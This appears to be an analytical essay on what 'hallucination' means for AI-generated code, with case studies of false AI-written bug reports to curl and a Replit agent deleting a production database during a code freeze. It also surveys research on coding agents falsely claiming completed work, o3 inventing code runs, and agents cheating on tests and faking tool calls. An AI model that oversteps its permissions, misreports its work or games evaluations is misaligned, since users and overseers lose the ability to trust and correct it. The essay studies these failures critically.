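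Miranda-Pena and colleagues, whose tests of static analysis are described earlier, start from a textbook by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin that defines a hallucination as a response "that is not faithful to the facts of the world". For code, they take the facts to be the existing libraries and APIs and whatever the user has provided. They compare a syntax error to a grammatical mistake and say that not all errors are hallucinations.

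However, they counted hallucinations automatically by looking for four kinds of Python error message, for a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute and a wrong type. This doesn't quite match the definition. For `json.load("settings.json")`, Python reports a missing attribute because `json.load` tries to use a `read` function that a piece of text doesn't have. The line would count as a hallucination even though the model invented nothing.

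In their 2025 literature review, Gao, Fan and colleagues sort hallucinations into three categories. Factuality covers code that gets facts about libraries or the programming language wrong, faithfulness covers code that departs from the request, and compatibility covers code that doesn't suit the user's system. They include violations of "logic flow" under faithfulness, but when they compare hallucinations with mistakes, they list "wrong logic" under mistakes. Their example of faulty logic returns a number unchanged if it is positive and reverses its sign otherwise. This correctly calculates the absolute value, so it is wrong only if the user asked for something else.

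They also label `pritn("Hello")` a mistake and a call to a nonexistent `calculateSquareRoot()` a hallucination. Python reports both as undefined names if a program calls them directly, but `pritn` is obviously a misspelling of `print`, while `calculateSquareRoot` looks like a function that somebody might have written.

### Four faults under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to four faults. In the last one, the code does what the user wanted and only the comment is false. For the literature review, "both" means that its categories and its comparison with mistakes lead to different answers.

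| Fault | Dasu and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Miranda-Pena and colleagues | Gao, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing module: `import securehashlib` | Hallucination | Hallucination (naming) | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Wrong loop bound: `sum(range(1, 10))` for 1 to 10 inclusive | Error | Hallucination (logic) | Error | Both |
| Real function, wrong purpose: `sorted(names)` to rearrange `names` itself | Error, unless the model claims that it does this | Hallucination (logic) | Error | Hallucination (API misuse) |
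| False comment: `ordered = sorted(names)`, with a note that this also rearranges `names` | Hallucination | Not counted | Not counted | Hallucination |

The missing module is the only case on which all four agree. Tian and colleagues miss the false comment because they judge a program by running it, and a comment has no effect on the result. Miranda-Pena and colleagues could include the comment under the textbook definition, since it misstates what a Python function does, but their method also misses it because it causes no error message.

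Broad definitions of "hallucination" are the least useful to programmers, who already have the word "bug" for a wrong loop bound. A narrower use also fits how people repair code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers. Respondents said that faults from a misunderstood request were harder to fix than other kinds and needed a new prompt or a lot of manual work. When the model had invented an object, giving it more information often helped. Programmers who know which fault they have can choose between restating the request and pasting in the documentation. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) uses the word narrowly, listing "hallucinated object" as one of several bug patterns.

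Gao, Tahir and colleagues treat hallucination as a root cause of bugs, not a type of bug. In their abstract, they attribute a substantial proportion of the most common bugs to it, but only a small proportion of the 126 studies they reviewed named it as a cause. Calling hallucination a cause also explains very little. If "hallucination" means that a model wrote something nonexistent, saying that hallucination caused a call to a nonexistent function only repeats that the function does not exist.

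### What happens to the published rates

A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on the definition used. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4 had an overall hallucination rate of 33%. About seven in ten of those hallucinations were logic deviations, meaning programs that can run normally but give the wrong result. On the 530 samples meant to trigger missing or wrongly loaded modules, GPT-4 produced only three such faults, or 0.57%. People worried about slopsquatting would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from people worried about wrong answers.

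A single rate can also hide differences between models. StarCoder 16B and LLaMA-2 7B had overall rates of 49.2% and 49.4% in those tests, but on the samples about modules, StarCoder's rate was 9% and LLaMA-2's was 71%.

None of these figures is a rate for everyday programming. Tian and colleagues built each part of their test from problems on which models had often failed in the way that part measures. Impossible requests also produce different figures from solvable problems, so comparing the 33% for GPT-4 with the 54% from Dasu and colleagues cannot show whether models are getting better or worse.

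Even a hallucination rate for packages alone can mix names that do not exist with real packages that are the wrong ones. Raj and Sahu checked 823 package names from small coding models and labelled 179 (21.7%) as hallucinated. About half of the 179 exist on PyPI, but the classifier flagged them because their registry information looked suspicious. One was `tabula`, an old text-formatting package that models confuse with `tabula-py`. Counting only the names that do not exist would lower the rate to about 11%. Both figures are useful, since a programmer who installs `tabula` gets the wrong software, but only the lower one measures how often the models named a package that does not exist.

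## False bug reports sent to curl

A programmer can look up whether a package exists, but not whether a description of a bug is true. The developers of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, have had to judge hundreds of such descriptions. The software has an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other products. Until January 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, the bugs that an attacker can exploit. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has published many of the false reports and kept a running record of the burden they put on the project.

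### An overflow that could not happen

In December 2023, a user of HackerOne, a website that handles bug reports, told curl's developers about a flaw in their code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. In *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, hackers_ (2024) blamed a call to `strcpy`. This C function copies text into a buffer, a reserved piece of memory, without checking that it fits. Text that is too long overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who controls the text can sometimes take over the program.

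The call was real, and hackers_ linked to the exact line. This is the code around it as it stood in 2025, slightly shortened:

```c
char keyval[40];
if(randlen >= sizeof(keyval))
  return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;
strcpy(keyval, randstr);
```

The buffer has room for 40 characters, and curl stops before the copy if the text would not fit. The text is always shorter than that, because curl makes it from 16 random bytes, using an encoding that turns every three bytes, or part of three, into four characters. The result is 24 characters, plus one to mark the end. hackers_ wrote that to reproduce the flaw, somebody should provide a value longer than the buffer. However, an attacker has no way to provide this value.

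Every name in the submission existed and the general warning about `strcpy` was sound, but the reported overflow did not exist. Security guides often warn about `strcpy`, so a model probably gives such a warning a high probability wherever the function appears. Whether the warning applies depends on the lines above the call and on where the copied text comes from.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024), Stenberg described how he handled a report of an overflow in curl. The report looked better than most people's first submissions. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, he had read the code three times and still could not find the overflow. He asked where it was, got several wrong answers, and closed the report that afternoon. He could not be certain that a model had written the replies, though they showed several signs of it.

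In October 2025 somebody else reported the same `strcpy` call. This submitter disclosed using AI and said they had checked everything by hand. They quoted the length check and calculated the correct sizes, 25 and 40, but rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 on the grounds that `strcpy` is "inherently unsafe". They included a test server that prints "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED!" when it receives a header that every WebSocket client sends. The server would print the same message if curl did not contain `strcpy` at all, so the test does not show that the flaw exists.

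Stenberg's public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries by November 2025, at least seven of them about `strcpy`. The next month, the project banned the function from its code. Stenberg's main reason, given in *no strcpy either* (2025), was that decades of editing can separate a length check from the copy that depends on it. The false reports therefore had some value as maintenance advice. He also called `strcpy` "a honey pot" for hallucinated claims, but expected chatbots to produce complaints about something else.

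### A crash in a function that does not exist

The submission that exhausted Stenberg's patience arrived on 4 May 2025. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could crash curl, or perhaps run code on the user's computer, by sending two streams of data that each depended on the other. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The submission included a patch to turn aioquic, a real Python tool, into the malicious server, and output from a debugger, a program that shows where another program stopped. According to this output, curl crashed in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, with part of the processor's memory full of the code for the letter A. That is a classic sign of an overflow, because testers often use a long row of As as filler.

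curl's developers found out by trying to follow the instructions. Purdy (2025), in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, reported that the patch did not fit the latest versions of aioquic. When they asked about this, the submitter explained what a cyclic dependency is, which nobody had asked, and gave basic instructions for applying a patch, but never sent one that worked. The submitter also cited functions that do not exist in the libraries curl uses.

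The function in the debugger output was presumably one of these. If so, nobody recorded that crash, since a debugger cannot stop in a function that doesn't exist. evilginx had labelled the debugger output "Expected Output". The patch also contains odd identifiers. The version-control program git identifies each version of a file by a code calculated from its contents. These codes normally look random, but the ones in the patch are `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`.

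A made-up function name in a bug report is the same kind of invention as `json.load_file`, but no compiler or interpreter would reject it, because the report is only text.

### Why refuting a report takes an expert

The WebSocket report resembles the 43% of hallucinations in the study by Dasu and colleagues that could compile and run. The code was correct and had been running for years, and only the report's description of it was wrong. Running curl would not have shown whether the overflow was real, because a program with a real overflow also works normally until it receives input that triggers it.

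A developer also has to prove more than a submitter does. One input that causes an overflow is enough to prove it exists, but ruling it out means showing that no input can cause it, by tracing where the text comes from and how long it can get. Stenberg did this in minutes for a few lines of WebSocket code, but it would take far longer for a claim that involves several libraries.

Good English, detail and a proposed fix used to suggest that someone had worked hard on a report, but a model can now supply all three with almost no human effort. Stenberg observed in his January 2024 post that better-looking bad reports are worse because they take longer to dismiss. Developers can't simply distrust polished writing, since many people who find real flaws use AI to write in a foreign language. The reliable evidence is a demonstration that would fail if the flaw did not exist, which the person reporting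 it can run before anyone else spends time on the claim.

### What the reports cost

By January 2024, people had sent 415 reports to curl's bug bounty programme. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and the other 66% described neither. Most reports were therefore already worthless before many people used chatbots to write them, but Stenberg said the worthless ones had been quick to recognise.

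In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July 2025 that about 5% of that year's reports to curl had identified genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. The 20% covers only the reports he could recognise as a model's work. He called the other bad reports "human slop", but suspected that many of them also involved AI.

Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When about 15% of reports were genuine, the team dealt with five or six other reports for every real vulnerability. At 5%, it dealt with 19 others, or about 28 to 228 hours of work by the same estimates. Some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

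Stenberg announced in May 2025 that he would ban anyone who submitted AI slop, and the project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 since 2019. He blamed AI only in part, writing that researchers may already have found the easy flaws and that some submitters preferred arguing for a finding to helping fix it. Unlike curl, comparable programmes for Ruby, Node and Rails had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the previous year.

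### When the reports became accurate

In the May 2025 announcement, which Willison republished, Stenberg said that he had seen no valid security reports made with AI help. That changed in September, when Joshua Rogers sent a long list of bugs found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI tool for analysing code. According to *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties*, the list had led to 22 fixes by then, and Stenberg credited "a clever person using a powerful tool". In May 2026, Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for vulnerabilities.

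One of the real flaws was in curl's WebSocket code, where a malicious server could make curl send out memory from beyond the end of a buffer. curl's official records credit Anthropic with finding it. The flaw occurs because GnuTLS, an encryption library, sometimes reports having sent more bytes than curl gave it. This sounds less likely than an overflow in `strcpy` but is true, so plausibility is a poor way to sort these reports.

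Two scans by Anthropic show which parts of a model's explanations still go wrong. The first used the company's Mythos model. The second came from its OSS-Scanner service, whose results Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described in November 2026. curl's developers judged every claimed vulnerability:

| Developers' verdict | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
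| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

OSS-Scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Its error rate is therefore 9% if an error means reporting a fault that doesn't exist, and 89% if it also includes reporting a real fault that isn't a vulnerability. The second figure is high partly because the developers had recently tightened their criteria for vulnerabilities. Stenberg also noted that human reporters often misjudge whether a fault is a vulnerability. The claim in the last row is the most worrying because the suggested patch would have replaced safe code with code that had the flaw the claim described.

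According to Stenberg, invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Ending the bounty may have helped, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because reports kept coming and by May were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Better models more easily explain why reports became both more frequent and more accurate.

Accurate reports have taken more work than false ones, because someone has to fix the vulnerabilities they describe. The developers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could recover. Their October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026) rated one of them high severity, a level that curl had used only twice since 2021. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess them. By November 2026, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and every report in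 the preceding few months had involved AI in some way.

### Hallucination, slop or unverified report

In his 2024 post, Stenberg called the false claims "hallucinations". By 2025 he mostly wrote "AI slop", and when he closed the bounty he wrote of "made up lies". Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) used "confabulations" as another name for slop.

"The AI hallucinated a vulnerability" describes only the first of two events. A model wrote something false about a piece of code, and then a person sent it to the curl project as a finding. The false claim does very little harm if the person checks it or never acts on it. Sending it used up hours of other people's time, and the phrase understates the sender's responsibility for that.

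Some submitters influenced what the model wrote. Stenberg told Purdy about one who had accidentally pasted the prompt into the report. The prompt ended with "and make it sound alarming", so the submitter had asked for that tone. Even a plain request to find a vulnerability implies that one exists, much as the request for `dotenv-vault-lite` implied that the package existed.

The word "lies" puts the blame on a person, but often too much of it. Stenberg thought that many submitters sincerely believed they were helping and had fallen for the marketing of AI. The word suits somebody who vouches for checks that never took place, but not a beginner who trusted a chatbot.

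"Slop" has the advantage of covering careless work by people as well as by models, but it is a judgement of quality and does not specify whether a claim is false. Some opponents of AI now use it for anything a model helped to make, so Stenberg no longer applies it to the reports curl receives, which he finds too long but usually correct.

"Unverified report" is a better name for what curl received in 2023 and 2025. Only a person or an organisation files a report, and "unverified" identifies the step they skipped. The model's output is only a false claim about the code. The term also works when no individual decides to send a report, as with OSS-Scanner, whose findings arrived in an automated email. Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities without verifying them, and curl's developers spent days determining that five were real.

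## Coding agents that report work they did not do

A coding agent's account of its own work is harder to check than a false bug report, which curl's developers could compare with the code it described. An agent usually finishes a task with a short message about what it did, and many users rely on that message because they did not watch the work. If the message reports a test that the agent never ran, it misleads the user even when the code is correct.

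### A laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out reasoning before it answers, in conversations where it had no tool for running code. The model still often wrote that it had run code. In one conversation, it wrote that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer.

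The model also defended these claims. When a user asked for a large prime number, it gave one and described checking it with Python. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, the model's reply still described a Python check and attributed the error to miscopying the number.

The training text is probably part of the cause. People who answer programming questions online often write that they ran the code on their own machine, and some name the machine. A model trained on these answers is therefore most likely to answer "How did you get this number?" by describing a person running a program, whether or not the model can run one.

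Training may have rewarded such accounts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Kalai and colleagues described a similar reward for guessing, but here the model gains by appearing to have finished. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work, 0.4 for an honest report of half-finished work, and 0 when it catches a false claim. A model that has done half the work will score higher on average by claiming to have finished if the grader catches fewer than 60% of false claims.

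Transluce's researchers suggested a further cause, which applies to models that reason before answering. The system discarded o3's reasoning before the user's next message, so if the user asked how o3 had found a number, the model's input contained the number but not the reasoning behind it. The model then produced a plausible account of what it had done. This helps explain why o3 defended its claims, but it is a weaker explanation of why o3 made them, since the reasoning was still available when the model wrote its first answer.

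### The deleted database

Three months later, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an agent from the company Replit. Nine days into the work, according to a press account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the agent deleted a database of business executives' contacts. It was a production database, the live one that the app depended on. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything.

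Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July 2025. In his next post, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that Replit had told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. He also accused the agent of creating fake data and fake reports and of lying about a unit test, which checks one small part of a program. On a podcast, he said the agent "lied on purpose".

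Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that the company began automatically separating production databases from development databases, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

In his reply, Masad attributed only the deletion to the agent. The remedy did not depend on the agent's state of mind either, because an agent without access to the production database cannot delete it.

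The press was less restrained. An SFist headline (2025) had the agent panicking, deleting the data and then hallucinating a cover-up. "Hallucinating" and "cover-up" conflict, because hallucination is involuntary and a cover-up is deliberate. "Cover-up" is also an odd term for the false statement about the rollback, which made the damage look worse than it was. Lemkin thought the agent either had fabricated the answer or did not know about the recovery options. The Stack criticised his "blithe acceptance" of the agent's answer, with some justice, since a single rollback attempt disproved it.

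### Why "I panicked" is not an explanation

When Lemkin pressed the agent about the deletion, its reply looked like a confession. Tom's Hardware quoted it as writing that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", had "panicked", and had run database commands without permission. In a longer version, the agent wrote that it did so after seeing empty results from the database.

The apology mixes statements that somebody could check with one that nobody could:

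| What the agent wrote | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the production data | Look at the database and the command log | True, as Masad confirmed |
| A rollback was impossible | Try the rollback | False |
| It panicked | No available check | Unknown |

The agent wrote its apology as it did its code, one token at a time, from an input that by then included Lemkin's instructions and complaints. People who destroy something at work and then apologise often write that they panicked, so the word is a likely continuation whatever caused the deletion. To test this, a researcher could give the same conversation to a different model and ask it to explain the deletion as if it were responsible. If that model also wrote "I panicked", the phrase would be better evidence of how people apologise than of what happened.

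In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC, an American privacy organisation, make this argument about chatbots in general. When the social network X temporarily banned Grok, the chatbot that runs on it, users asked Grok why and got inconsistent answers, until Elon Musk wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". They also describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son became delusional while using it. ChatGPT produced long, remorseful answers, which Williams and Tobin-Miyaji consider an imitation of the language people use to analyse errors.

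Williams and Tobin-Miyaji go further and claim that such systems cannot gain insight into their own workings. The best-known experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

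The model had learned to add one way, but it had learned to explain addition from text written by people who add another way. Its explanation was fluent and described a correct method, but not the one the model had used. One sum cannot prove that every such explanation is wrong. Still, the researchers discovered the mismatch only because they could examine the network, while Lemkin had only the agent's text.

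An agent's explanation can still help a developer decide where to look. If the agent writes that it saw empty results, the developer can search the log for a query that returned nothing just before the deletion. If there is one, the clue is that log entry rather than the agent's apology.

### How often agents overstate their work

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test that counts an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that its own transcript contradicts. This does not require anyone to judge the agent's motives. They gave 12 models five review jobs, including a security audit of 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files were small enough for every model to take in at once. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's input.

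Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the final response claimed a complete review. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap. In the other 19.6% or so, it disclosed the gap.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that reported a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

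Smyth and colleagues designed long, tedious jobs because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not apply to everyday programming. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and agents, and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

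That figure covers a wide range of faults. A separate set of cases, in which agents admitted errors after being challenged, illustrates the range. One agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. A third added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction because each began with a comment. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the 339 claims in this set, though the agents had often done some of the work they reported.

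Transluce found a far lower rate in the same collection. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Zhang counted only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences as severe, so a miscounted list of files would not qualify. The two studies are compatible, but each alone would give a very different impression of how trustworthy agents are.

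Developers publish their own measurements under several names. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, which describe the testing of each model, include scores for "false completion claims" by its Claude 5 models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The improvement on Anthropic's test may well be real but not extend to reviews of hundreds of files.

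Anthropic uses "hallucination" for a related fault. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says an "input hallucination" occurs when the model claims to have tools it was not given or invents the contents of missing input. By these labels, o3's claim to have a MacBook would be a hallucination, while a claim to have finished an unfinished review would be a false completion claim. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its system card for o3 reports a "hallucination rate" on factual questions, while its card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours, meaning behaviours that differ from what the developer or user wants.

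METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, also writes that models "overclaim", but its best-known measurements concern cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a test score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues note that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks and also found agents that fabricated accomplishments.

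Cheating and false reporting are different faults, since an agent can cheat and then admit it, but they often occur together. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked.

| Source | Term | What counts | Result |
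|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaiming | A claim of a complete review when files remain unopened | 52.8% of incomplete reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful reporting | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | 37.24% of reports |
| Anthropic, according to Digital Applied | Dishonest summary | A dishonest summary of coding work | 4.6% for Fable 5 |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | A flagrant or consequential false impression of success | 1.8% of public sessions |

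Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could catch these claims by comparing a report with the log of the work. When they only asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught about 60% of them. When they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of error they had catalogued, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A second model can therefore do much of the checking if it has the log.

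### When a false report is a lie

Under the traditional definition, a person lies by stating something they believe to be false in order to deceive somebody. This excludes honest mistakes, which the speaker believes, and fiction, which is not meant to deceive anyone. To apply the definition to a model, researchers need evidence that it had the correct information and that its false statement served to mislead.

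Researchers can check whether a model has the relevant information by asking it the same question in different contexts. The MASK test asks a model a question, then pressures it to contradict its answer. If the answer changes only under pressure, ignorance is a poor explanation. Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty on this test. The more recent Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models under pressure, and Anthropic wrote that it more often went along with instructions to assert claims "it knows to be false". Researchers could test a claim like o3's in the same way, by asking the model in a fresh conversation whether it can run code. If it answers "no", it has the relevant information in at least some contexts.

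A model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. In one session Zhang describes, the agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that kept failing. Its reasoning included the sentence "There's one test that I removed", but its summary for the user marked the conversion as complete and did not mention the deletion. Halstead and Westover had earlier described similar cases with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They asked it to carry out exactly a long algorithm that was beyond its abilities, and found that its reasoning frequently revealed what they call intentional deception.

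This reasoning is better evidence than "I panicked", although both are generated text, because the model wrote it before the summary and used it as input. The sentence about the deleted test therefore shows that the correct information was available, even if the rest of the reasoning is a poor guide to why the model left it out. The word "panicked" appeared only after the deletion and could not have influenced it.

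A model does not always use the information available to it. An agent that has opened 235 of 240 files might lose count, as a person might. That is a reasonable excuse for missing a few files, but in OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Delegation can also partly excuse a false report. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents assigned parts of a job) without verifying them. If a subagent falsely reports that it read everything, the main agent's false report is closer to a mistake.

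Researchers can also look inside the network. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it internally treated a situation as a test and let this shape its choices. The company found fairly strong signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts. Researchers could use the same method to look for signs that a model represents a job as unfinished while reporting that it is finished. The 43% figure is also a reason for caution about every laboratory figure in this section, because a model that recognises a test may report its work differently than it would in ordinary use.

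Evidence of a purpose is harder to find. One clue is the direction of the errors, because honest mistakes should sometimes make the work look worse than it was. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which agents built other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This shows a bias towards reporting success, but not necessarily a purpose, because a model trained mostly on reports of finished work would have the same bias.

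A better experiment would change what agents stand to gain by giving two groups the same job and telling only one that a program will compare their reports with their logs. If the warned agents opened more files than the others, the warning would merely have made them more careful. If they opened the same number but reported which files they had skipped, they could have reported accurately all along, and their honesty would depend on the chance of being caught.

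In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. METR's investigation, as Smyth and colleagues summarise it, found that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This is much stronger evidence of deception than anything known about o3's laptop or Replit's rollback, because an unfounded guess does not explain why an agent would fake a record it expected somebody to inspect.

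### The case against each word

Some people want to replace "hallucination" with "lying" because they think the usual word excuses too much. Bartak (2026), in *Stop Calling It Hallucination. It's Lying*, concedes the technical point about intent but argues that a clinical word for an involuntary symptom leads users to do the wrong thing. The objection has force when agents falsely claim to have finished work. If OpenAI's account of o3 is right, the company's own graders encouraged such claims, and "hallucination" hides this by suggesting a random malfunction. The word also suggests the wrong fix. Showing a model the documentation may correct an invented function, but an agent that overstates its work already has the log of what it did.

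"Lying" has the opposite fault, because it implies an intent to deceive that researchers have rarely demonstrated. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations that do not require intent. A model may have learned to produce whatever the grader accepts as a sign of completion. Or its training tasks may have been so easy that it always did the work it reported, so it never learned to distinguish finishing from claiming to have finished. The difference would appear only later, on longer jobs. The word "lying" can also lead users to blame the agent and overlook the people who designed its rewards.

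The evidence so far suggests that these claims reflect a trained tendency that sometimes amounts to deception. OpenAI tried to correct the tendency in o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the three later GPT-5.6 models on OverclaimBench were misleading, because they either claimed to be complete or did not disclose the gap. Those review tasks were long but possible, so the training on impossible tasks may not have carried over.

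"False completion claim" is the most useful of the developers' terms because anyone with the log can check whether it applies without deciding what the agent intended. It fits o3's claim that it ran code on a MacBook less well, because the user had asked how the model reached an answer. "The model claimed to have run code but had no way to run it" is longer than "hallucinated" or "lied", but it is accurate whether or not the model meant to deceive, and users who read it know they need to run the code themselves.

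## Bullshit, confabulation, fabrication: the proposed replacements

In the philosophical sense, bullshitting means making statements without caring whether they are true. It doesn't require believing they are false, as lying does. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "bullshit" describes language models better than "lying" or "hallucination" does. Other writers prefer "confabulation", "fabrication" or "mirage".

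### The case for "bullshit"

The argument starts from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter, such as a student who discusses a book without having read it, ignores the truth and may be right by accident. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt added the condition that the bullshitter always tries to deceive people about "his enterprise". The student pretends to be reporting on the book while trying to get through the class.

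Some of Frankfurt's own examples don't meet this condition. Few advertisers expect anyone to think they believe their slogans. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguished hard bullshit, where the speaker hides their indifference to the truth, from soft bullshit, where the speaker is indifferent but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about it.

Hicks and colleagues then argued that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it can't intend to convey the truth. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing, humanlike text. They distinguished ChatGPT from a rock, which also has no interest in the truth, because ChatGPT produces sentences that look like assertions. They were less sure about hard bullshit, but argued that if ChatGPT's function of imitating a human speaker can count as an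 intention, then it intends to mislead people about what it is doing.

On this view, true outputs are bullshit too, because a model writes the real function name `json.load` and the nonexistent `json.load_file` by the same process, with the same indifference to the truth.

*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, objects to "hallucination" mainly because the word suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false. It compares a chatbot with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyes normally inform him about the world and have failed him once, whereas a chatbot, the article argues, never tries to represent the world. The article also raises the concern that treating the program as an agent shifts blame away from its programmers and users.

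### Replies to the Glasgow paper

The first half of the argument proves too much. Python's error message about `json.load_file` looks like an assertion, and Python has no intentions, so by this reasoning the message is soft bullshit, even though programmers should trust such messages. If the message isn't bullshit because Python's developers designed it to be accurate, then the label depends on a system's design, and language models differ in design. Fisher (2024) makes a related argument in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, that models with suitable guardrails need not bullshit and that the tendency depends on how each model is made.

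One piece of evidence in the Glasgow paper is also out of date. The paper argued that if hallucination were the right description, connecting a model to real sources should fix the problem, and it reported that attempts to fix it this way had failed. In programming, such attempts now often succeed. In tests by Ashik and colleagues, models were more likely to write working code when given documentation, and coding agents that run their own code catch most invented functions.

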